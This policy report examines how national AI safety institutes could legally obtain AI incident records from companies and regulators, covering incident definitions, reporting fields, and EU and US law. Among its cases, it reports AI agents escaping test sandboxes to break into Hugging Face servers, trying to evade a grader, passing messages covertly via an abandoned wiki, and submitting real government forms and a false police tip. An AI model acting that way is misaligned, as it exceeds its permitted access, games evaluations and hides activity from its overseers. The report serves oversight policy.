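# Legal access for national AI safety institutes to incident data held by companies and sector regulators

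## AI safety institutes, incident records and who holds them

An AI safety institute is a national public body that tests and studies advanced AI for risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan set up its own in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups these three as a first wave because all are technical government bodies that work only on the safety of the most advanced AI systems and have no regulatory powers. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

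Four more jurisdictions had a similar body by October 2024. Singapore had refocused an existing research centre on safety. Canada had committed C$50 million but had published little about its plans. France had an evaluation centre within an AI policy that gave more weight to innovation. The European Union's AI Office does much of what an institute does but, unlike the others, also regulates AI across the EU market. Resources differed widely. The UK had committed around £100 million and hired dozens of researchers, while the US institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff.

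The institutes mainly evaluate AI models. Staff give a model a series of tasks and record what it can do, for example whether it could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The institutes also do research, help write standards and act as a go-between for governments and industry.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published at the institute's founding, says that the institute "is not a regulator", that it has no responsibility for release decisions, and that its information channels with companies run "on a voluntary basis". Ministers acknowledged in the same paper that developers lacked clear channels for sharing information with government. They also expected some of the institute's work on social harms to draw on usage data and incident reports, but gave it no power to require their disclosure.

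### Where incident records arise

An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, though each law defines it more narrowly. For example, a hospital might use a chatbot to sort patients by urgency, and the chatbot might rate a heart attack as minor, so that treatment comes late. The company that built the underlying model is the developer ("provider" in EU law). The hospital is the deployer, because it uses the system in its own work, and the patient is the affected person. A report may go to the sector regulator, which here would be the authority that supervises medical devices. Each of these parties ends up with different information about the incident.

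| Link in the chain | Records that arise there |
|---|---|
| Developer | Logs of what the model received and produced, internal alerts, investigation reports |
| Deployer | Logs of its own use of the system, staff reports, complaints |
| Affected person or organisation | Direct evidence of the harm, such as medical notes or security logs |
| Sector regulator | Formal reports from the firms it supervises, inspection findings |
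| Press and public databases | News stories, and entries that others compile from them |

Hospitals, banks and their regulators each see only some of the incidents involving a model. A hospital can see what a chatbot did on its own wards. A medical regulator learns of incidents in hospitals, and a financial regulator of those in banks. If the same fault in one model misleads a hospital in March and a bank in April, each regulator may receive a report that looks like an isolated case, and neither has a reason to contact the other.

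The developer holds the fullest records, and they can be enormous. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude, the company's family of models, had got into the real systems of three organisations during tests. Staff found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of a model's working sessions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, that this search missed. Staff found it in August only because they were assembling a further set of transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no other case as severe. No outsider could have run the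 wider search without the company's help.

### Testing a model and reading its incident records

Many institutes already have access to models through agreements with developers, usually made without legal compulsion, that let institute staff run their own tests, often before the public can use the model. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at the White House, which turned an ad hoc review process into a more formal scheme that encourages companies to share certain proprietary models with the government as close to public release as possible.

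When an AI safety institute tests a model, it learns what the model can do in conditions the tester chose. An incident record can show what a model did in unplanned conditions, how long the company took to notice, and which safeguards failed. A company may be willing to allow testing but reluctant to share its incident records. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a candid account of a failure is as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next one.

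Voluntary testing may make an institute reluctant to ask for incident records. Araujo and colleagues report that critics worry the first wave of institutes' closeness to industry, though productive, could affect their impartiality. An institute that needs a company's goodwill to see its next model has some reason not to press for embarrassing logs about the last one. Outsiders can't easily judge how strong that incentive is in practice.

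### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards turned down, and had tried to keep the models off the internet. They got online anyway and searched for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first of the two companies to disclose the incident. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, it said it had detected the intrusion itself. It had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but did not know which model was behind them. It had also reported the break-in to law enforcement, and it cited no particular duty to do so. That is the earliest notice to any public authority that either company has described, and Hugging Face could not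 name the developer in it.

OpenAI had the missing information about the Hugging Face break-in for some time without recognising it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw an agent break the rules by accessing the internet. The leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not understand how much this mattered, and the tests resumed. A security alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, and a day later staff connected the activity to the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face and, on 21 July, the public.

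It is much less clear when OpenAI told any government. In its 21 July statement and later updates, OpenAI (2026) named Hugging Face, the security firm CrowdStrike, the research groups METR and Redwood Research, the vendor of the software that the models had exploited, and the owners of other affected services, but it listed no public body among those it had informed. On 23 July a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's top technology adviser, had received a briefing (Reuters, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, 2026). Six weeks after the announcement, members of Congress were still trying to find out who else knew. Representative Greg Casar had asked OpenAI whether it had shared information about the incident with law enforcement or any government agency, and on 2 September he wrote back, "Your response names none" (Casar, 2026).

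OpenAI probably had no legal duty to tell anyone in government about the breach. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) call the company's account voluntary and say the state reporting laws arguably did not apply. A California official told a hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" in that state's law, Mission Local reported.

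Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, saw some of the logs in an investigation agreed with OpenAI and published their findings on 26 August. Casar was dissatisfied with the terms. He said the investigators had six days of supervised access and could look only at the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signs in May and the models' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. He is a critic and wanted the logs published, which is more than an institute would need. But his complaint is a fair one about any access that depends on consent, because the company under investigation has a large say in what the investigators may look at.

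Testing access would not have filled the gap. AISI, the British institute, had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and OpenAI's statement cited that evaluation as evidence that such models could sustain long, complex attacks. But a capability test could not have revealed that agents inside OpenAI had been getting onto the internet since May. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a sharing scheme timed around public releases would not have covered it.

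An institute that relied on public sources would at first have had very little information about the Hugging Face breach. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public database of AI incidents. The summary in its 20 July entry, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), is three machine-written sentences long and does not name a developer.

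### Anthropic's disclosure of October 2026

In Anthropic's case, by contrast, the developer found the events in its own records and then told the people affected, most of whom had not noticed anything wrong. Anthropic's public account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), covers several kinds of behaviour, including models submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting round a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

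The visa forms drew the most attention. Anthropic had asked a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Hoefer recounts that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It submitted 20 incomplete applications for non-immigrant visas this way, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said that the model had not compromised the department's systems. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October and the White House a day later.

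In a second case, on 18 July, another Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The department's systems flagged it as spam and it went no further. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic found the submission on 28 September. Anthropic notified the department in the week of 5 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable", a remark also reported in The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

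Nearly all of that delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew what had happened. The company took 72 days to find the tip and about a week and a half at most to report it. It took roughly four months or more to find the visa application sent in May. An institute with a legal power to demand records would have gained nothing by using it in August unless it could also make the company search, because Anthropic did not yet know it had anything to hand over.

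No general US law required these reports. CNA explained in September that federal law contained no broad obligation on developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force that oversees AI development, nevertheless declared on 9 October that notification "is not optional" and that companies must disclose incidents immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the developers. But Curi and colleagues noted that the task force did not make clear what would happen to a company that did not disclose an incident. The task force pointed to a memorandum of understanding with the leading labs, but such agreements are usually not legally binding. Within days, three federal agencies, including CAISI's parent body,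 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary guidance with channels for sharing incident information.

Anthropic also left the names of the organisations involved and some of the detail out of the published report, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A foreign institute reading the report would therefore not have learned whose form the model had submitted. These are good reasons to withhold facts from the public, but weaker reasons to withhold them from a public body that studies such failures and can keep them confidential.

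### The question of a legal right

The law could give an institute access to records like these in two ways, depending on who holds them. For companies, the obvious tool is an information notice, a formal demand for specified records by a deadline, with a penalty for refusal. Sector regulators often have to keep the records they receive confidential, so the law would need a statutory gateway, a provision that lets or obliges one public body to disclose such information to another. The two bodies would also need a working agreement on how to use the gateway. Both tools have drawbacks. Companies must search for and redact records, regulators may fear that firms will tell them less, and an institute that has so far relied on cooperation would have to start making demands. A country has to decide which records, if any, are worth these drawbacks.

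## Which incident records are worth obtaining

How much incident data an institute can legally obtain depends on how the law defines an incident. Some definitions cover any event in which an AI system nearly caused harm, while others cover only events that caused death or serious injury. Drafters also have to decide how much detail to require, because a record that omits the model's version or how staff used it is seldom enough to show why something went wrong.

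### One event under several definitions

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* calls an event that could plausibly have led to such harm an "AI hazard" instead. The AI Incident Database, a public collection maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, without separating the two.

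The legal tests are much narrower, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues show in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" requires one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

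California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm, namely theft or alteration of model weights (the trained parameters of a model) that causes death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, requires no harm, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition.

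The Hugging Face breach shows how much turns on the wording, because its first stage, in May, apparently did no harm.

| Definition | Internet access in May | Break-in in July |
|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | No, though it may be a hazard | Probably, as harm to property |
| AI Incident Database | Arguably, as a near harm | Yes |
| EU serious incident | No | Only if the harm to property was serious, or the break-in breached obligations such as those on personal data |
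| California and New York critical safety incident | Probably not | Probably not |

These are readings of the text. Only the California entry for July has any official backing, from the state official who told a hearing that the breach fell short of the threshold, and even that entry is open to dispute. Nobody was hurt, so the rule on loss of control does not apply. But *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that the agents also tried to evade the automated scorer that graded them, in a test meant to measure hacking ability, not deception. A lawyer could argue that this was deception of the developer outside a test designed to provoke it. The argument would then depend on whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

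If a country had tied its institute's access to either legal test, the institute would probably have had no clear right to the records of the Hugging Face breach. An access law therefore needs its own, wider definition of an incident. This need not mean more compulsory reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats how far a risk has materialised and how reporting is enforced as separate choices. A country could require companies to report only the most serious events and still let its institute request records of the others.

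### Near misses, tests and internal use

Records of hazards and near misses are worth obtaining because they come earlier than records of harm and there are more of them. An institute entitled only to records of harm would have had no right to see the May warning at OpenAI while there was still time to act on it. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes a study of 266 safety events involving medical AI in the United States. Only 16% were associated with harm to a patient, while 66% were hazards and a further 4% were near misses in which a user spotted the danger and stepped in. A rule limited to harm would have covered about 43 of the 266 events and excluded the near misses, which are the best evidence of what prevents harm.

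Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries include near misses in their monitoring, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. They also cite the argument that some harms look trivial individually but are severe in aggregate.

The main drawback is volume. The first pass of Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and no institute could read a report on each. Incidents are also hard to count. In the OpenAI case, by Perez's account, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and 700 of them joined the attack. The law would have to specify whether that is one incident or 700, because existing definitions don't. A large store of near misses could also help attackers. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) warns that collected information about incidents and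 misuse could inform people with bad intentions.

Events in testing need a separate filter, because developers often run tests to make a model misbehave. If a model lies in a test of lying, that is a test result and does not need an incident report. A test becomes worth reporting when its effects reach the outside world, as they did with the visa forms and the false police tip, or when the model does something dangerous that the test was not designed to provoke. Excluding all tests and internal use would be a serious mistake. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that after OpenAI's disclosure, other developers quickly found similar incidents that no one had previously discovered or disclosed.

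A sensible compromise would give the institute individual records of events that caused serious harm and of events in which a model got past its developer's controls, even if no one was hurt. For all other near misses, companies could supply periodic counts by type, and the institute could call for the underlying records when a count looked odd.

### What deployers and developers each hold

In the earlier example of a hospital chatbot that rates a heart attack as minor, the hospital and the developer would each have part of the explanation.

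| Question | Deployer's records | Developer's records |
|---|---|---|
| What was the task? | Setting, purpose, role of the user | Full prompt, model version, settings |
| What did the system produce? | What appeared on the screen | Raw output, actions in other software, safety-filter flags |
| How did people respond? | Overrides, missed alerts, staff reports | Little or nothing |
| What happened next? | Outcomes, complaints | Similar complaints from other customers |

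A death described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) shows why an investigator needs a record of what the clinician saw as well as the tool's output. Clinics in the study were introducing AI Consult, a tool that raises red alerts when it detects a possible problem with a patient's care. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts recommending that staff reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because this was early in the rollout, when alerts were not reliably visible and the system did not yet track whether clinicians had acknowledged them. An investigator with only the tool's output would conclude that the clinician ignored correct advice. That could lead to the wrong remedy, since training might help if the clinician saw the alerts, but the screen needs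 fixing if they did not.

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), which sets out a method for reviewing failures of clinical AI, divides the work similarly. Frontline clinicians record what they can know immediately, such as the setting, the prompt, the output and, if they have it, the name of the tool. Investigators reconstruct the rest, and they should assess the tool together with the people and workflow around it.

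Staff reports and complaints also reveal failures that automated monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of failures in live generative AI cloud services, in which Yan and colleagues found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure may not hold for hospitals or banks. The share could well be higher there, because a chatbot that gives a confident wrong answer about chest pain may trigger no technical alarm.

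The company that built a model does not always have the model's usage logs. Stein and colleagues distinguish the developer from the model host, the company whose servers run the model. For example, Mistral developed Mistral Large, and Microsoft hosts it on Azure. The host receives and processes the usage data, although its customers often expect it to respect their privacy. If only developers had to answer information notices, a notice could therefore go to a company with no usage data to hand over.

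Matias and Zhang argue that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, make it harder for developers to observe incidents, and that reporting should therefore cover the whole chain of companies involved. If a bank runs an open-weight model on rented cloud servers, the cloud host still processes the data, but if the bank uses its own machines, it is the only source of incident records. An access law that named only developers would miss both cases.

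One advantage of open models for an investigator is that the institute can download the same model and rerun the prompt. This works only if the deployer recorded the exact version, settings and prompt, and is willing to help. Matias and Zhang describe how University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. In a real attack of that kind, the deployer would be the criminal, so the institute would have to rely on the victims' security logs.

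### What medical device reports reveal about AI

Sector regulators already collect incident reports that an institute could learn from, but the best-studied collection, MAUDE, is a disappointing source on AI. MAUDE is the database in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to 823 AI-enabled devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. Their makers may report more diligently, and the database does not record how often each device is used, so the counts do not show that these are the worst devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* likewise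 found that all 489 adverse events involved just 36 of the 691 devices it examined.

Many of the reports contain too little information to support a judgement. Babic and colleagues found that none of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, 73% did not indicate whether the reporter was a health professional (compared with 43% for medical devices in general), and 32% had no date (compared with about 22%). The labels are also unreliable. Two reports in the sample were classed as deaths, both involving the glucose monitor, but neither gave any sign that the device had played a part.

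The more basic problem is that the form was not designed for AI. A manufacturer picks a code for the problem, and the top-level code for software covers both ordinary programs and AI, according to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Nobody can therefore search for AI failures directly. Researchers have to start from a list of devices thought to contain AI and look up each by name. This misses any AI device not on the list and pulls in reports unrelated to AI, such as one from a user of the glucose monitor who had used an expired test strip. In the study that Macquarie University describes, 82% of the events involved problems with acquiring the data the AI needed. Only 11% involved the device itself, a category that includes faults in the algorithm.

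Other countries have the same difficulty. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 regulators' databases and found that most do not tag devices as AI-enabled, mainly because the standard naming systems for medical devices lack AI terms. The FDA keeps a separate list by hand, but its threshold for inclusion is unclear. In many countries the manufacturer decides whether to call its device AI, and marketing may influence that decision.

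Language models can fix some of these problems. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to assign new codes to 1,841 reports on AI-enabled devices, filed up to July 2025, without showing it the manufacturers' codes. Human reviewers then compared the two sets of codes in a sample of the reports where they differed. Excluding ties, the reviewers preferred the model's code 88% of the time for the type of event and 74% for the device problem. In one group of reports, the manufacturer had chosen "poor quality image" where the text described a broken ultrasound probe. An institute should therefore ask regulators for the full text of reports as well as the codes. However, a model cannot recover a date or software version that nobody recorded.

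Some failures will never appear in reports of single cases. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts every patient's chance of a disease at 80% when only 30% have it. No individual result is plainly wrong, and the fault shows only when someone compares many predictions with what happened. To find such faults, the institute would need performance data from deployers or developers, which incident forms do not collect.

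MAUDE covers one sector in one country, and other regulators may have better records. For instance, crash reports on automated vehicles come from a scheme built for that technology.

### A minimum set of fields

The OECD's common reporting framework is the closest thing to an international standard. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria, chosen from 88 candidates in four existing frameworks and databases. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date, the system's name and version, and the organisations that developed or deployed it are optional.

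That makes sense for a form anyone can fill in, since a patient may not know which model a hospital uses. A company or a regulator can usually find out, and Perset and colleagues expect some users of the framework to make more fields mandatory. The list below is a reasonable minimum for an institute.

| Field | When due | In the OECD framework |
|---|---|---|
| Reference number, and whether the report is a first, follow-up or final one | First report | No such field |
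| Who is reporting, and in what role | First report | Mandatory |
| What happened, in plain words | First report | Mandatory |
| Dates when the event began and when someone noticed it | First report | First date optional, second absent |
| System name and version, developer, deployer | First report | Optional |
| Suspected role of AI | First report | Mandatory |
| Harm or near miss, with type and severity | First report | Mandatory |
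| Live use, test or internal use | First report | No such field |
| Which logs exist, and who holds them | First report | No such field |
| Prompts, outputs, actions in other software, safety-filter flags | Later | No separate field |
| What users saw and did, including overrides | Later | Only broad options such as "human error" |
| Outcomes and number of people affected | Later | Optional |
| Likely cause, and what stopped the event | Later | Partly covered, mostly optional |
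| Amount of use over the same period | Later | Only the breadth of deployment, optional |

Reporters should be free to answer "unknown" at first. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that allows this for dates and numbers affected, and uses a reference number to link later reports to the first. If "unknown" were not allowed, a hospital might guess, or delay its report until it was certain. The question about logs comes early because companies delete logs, and the institute needs to know whom to ask while they still exist.

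The product version is an important part of an incident record and is easy to overlook. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software updates. A Reuters special report, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, describes a surgical navigation device that had been on sale for about three years before its maker added AI in 2021. Reports from before and after that change concern quite different products, and only a version number or a reliable date can separate them.

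Much of this would be easy to collect. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that two of the main public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, have only six fields in common, so even a short shared list of fields would make records easier to combine. Sector regulators could start by adding two questions to their existing forms: whether the reporter suspects that AI played a part, with "unknown" as a permitted answer, and which version of the system was running.

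## What current laws require to be reported, and to whom

Of the AI safety institutes in the EU, the US, the UK, South Korea, Japan, India and Australia, only the EU's AI Office appears to have a legal right to receive incident reports, and it has that right because it is also a regulator. Elsewhere, reports go to an emergency services office, a financial regulator, a data protection authority or a group of federal agencies, and the institute sees them only if someone passes them on. The table lists the main duties and requests as of early December 2026.

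| Law or request | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Institute's entitlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | AI Office: yes. National institutes: none |
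| EU AI Act, Article 26 (from December 2027) | Deployers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | Immediately | The provider, then the national authority | AI Office: through the national authority. National institutes: none |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | AI Office: yes. National institutes: none |
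| California SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | None, though the state may share reports |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) and Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incident | 72 hours in New York | State agencies; in New York, the Department of Financial Services | None |
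| White House demand, October 2026 | Developers | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | Federal officials, through a process still in design | None stated |
| US federal guidance, October 2026 | Developers | Control incidents and near misses | None (voluntary) | Three federal agencies, including CAISI's parent body | None |
| UK data protection law | Organisations that hold personal data | Personal data breach | 72 hours | Data protection regulator | None |

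### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk AI systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models. "High-risk" is a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants and AI in medical devices. Article 73 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident occurred. The provider has 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 if someone has died, and two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report first.

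The provider must then investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. This rule would help an institute, because retraining a model soon after an incident could destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

Under the EU AI Act, national authorities must immediately notify the European Commission of any serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it is in effect entitled to these reports. A national AI safety institute has no such entitlement unless its government has also made it an authority under the Act.

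Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 law that amended the Act, a company that develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it reports serious incidents directly to the AI Office, which then informs the national authority (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This rule would apply to a recruitment tool that a developer built on its own model. It does not cover regulated products such as medical devices, systems used in critical infrastructure or courts, or systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

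The Act also narrows the reporting duty where sector law already requires reports. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and the maker reports deaths and injuries under medical device law instead. In the earlier example of the hospital chatbot that rates a heart attack as minor, the report would therefore go to the medical regulator, assuming the chatbot counts as a device. It is unclear whether the report would reach the AI Office. The rule on notifying the Commission refers to "any serious incident", which might include one reported to a medical regulator under device law, but only if that regulator is also an authority under the AI Act.

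A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that financial firms already report major technology incidents under a separate EU law, so they must file a further report under the AI Act only for incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions. Article 73 does not apply to AI in cars, trains or drones, because the Act leaves those products almost entirely to their own sector rules.

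These exceptions reasonably spare companies from reporting the same event twice, but they cover health, finance and transport, where an AI failure can do great damage. Even the AI Office, which has better access than any other institute, depends on sector regulators for much of its information about incidents in those fields.

### The effect of the new EU dates

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that define and govern high-risk systems. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until the first of these dates, Article 73 probably covers no systems, because none is legally high-risk yet, though a regulator might read the text differently.

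The Act applies to a high-risk system on the market before those dates only if its design later changes significantly. A private clinic could buy a diagnostic tool in early 2028, use it for ten years without a significant design change, and never come under the reporting duty. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The postponement also affects deployers, whose duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the national authority. If it can't reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duty. Police forces do not have to hand over sensitive operational data. Telling the provider first makes sense for fixing faults quickly, since the provider can usually do most about them, but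 it also means that the company with the most to lose from a report learns of the incident before any public body does.

Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Banks keep these logs under financial services law instead. Six months is short given how long recent incidents have taken to find. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, and if a deployer had deleted its logs after six, nobody could have reconstructed the deployer's side of such an event.

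Companies that operate in several sectors have asked which form to use for which authority. Article 73 required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but it did not publish a draft until 26 September. With the draft, it invited examples of how the reporting duty overlaps with other reporting laws (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

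The Commission proposed a single reporting point for all digital incidents as part of a wider package that would also change the EU's data protection and cybersecurity laws. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that lawmakers separated the AI amendments from the package and passed them quickly, while the rest remained under negotiation. The AI amendments did not create the single reporting point. A single point would reduce paperwork for companies, but it would help an institute only if the law also gave the institute access to the reports.

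### General-purpose models in the EU

Article 55 of the EU AI Act matters more for AI safety institutes because it covers the companies whose models they test. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly those capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. The rule, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers to track and document serious incidents, and to report relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay".

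The Act sets no deadline in days, but the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply, does. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, companies have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* records that the Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. The template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

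An incident from 2026 shows how uncertain the duty to report is in practice. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over an abandoned German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to each other, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found it, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. A Commission spokesperson later said that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when. TNW points out that the date is crucial because the legal test is whether the company reported without undue delay. Reuters had established that OpenAI's leaders knew about the incident weeks before the company said anything in public.

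It is also unclear whether the wiki incident was reportable. All four branches of the EU definition require some harm or breach of the law, and nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable harm. OpenAI may have filed a report out of caution, or because the Commission wanted one.

The second case is a recently discovered incident known as "RubyGems". In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no incident report. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. A company with good lawyers can therefore report one strange event and not another, and an outsider can't tell whether it has broken the law.

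Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can also request documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, along with any further information it needs to assess the provider's compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a provider that fails to respond or gives incomplete or misleading answers faces a fine. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

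Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, citing Euronews, reports that the Commission considered the two companies' voluntary accounts of their cybersecurity tests insufficient. Its AI Office wrote to both asking for details of their security, external evaluations and monitoring. The form of the letters is not public, so it is unclear whether the companies had to answer.

Article 91 is a regulator's power, intended mainly for checking compliance. An institute often wants records for other reasons, such as finding out how often agents try to escape from tests, even when no company has broken a rule. The Commission can also send a request when its scientific panel, a group of independent experts, asks for information it needs for its own work. This is the closest the Act comes to a power to demand records for research.

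### Passing EU reports to other institutes

A report sent to the AI Office will not automatically reach the British or American institute. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information. They may request only data that are strictly necessary, and must delete them once they are no longer needed for the original purpose. These rules suit a regulator investigating one company but are awkward for an institute that wants to keep records for years and look for patterns.

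Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with foreign authorities under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. Arnold and Llerena see this as a way for the US to learn from reports that companies file in Europe. They make the same case for sharing between the US and its allies more generally, and describe AISI as a trusted source of expertise for American policymakers.

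Article 78(5) may not cover AISI or CAISI, because it refers to "regulatory authorities of third countries" and neither institute is a regulator. On a strict reading, the AI Office could share a confidential report with a British regulator but not with the British institute. The Commission might read the phrase more broadly, or a non-EU government could have a regulator receive the reports and pass them on, but in either case the institute would still have no right to the reports.

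Article 77 of the EU AI Act gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, a right to information about certain high-risk systems. If they need this information for their work, they can ask the market surveillance authority, which must provide it. Since the July amendments, the authority must also obtain the information from the provider or deployer if necessary. National AI safety institutes have no equivalent right, but lawmakers could create one by applying the same wording to them.

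### US state laws

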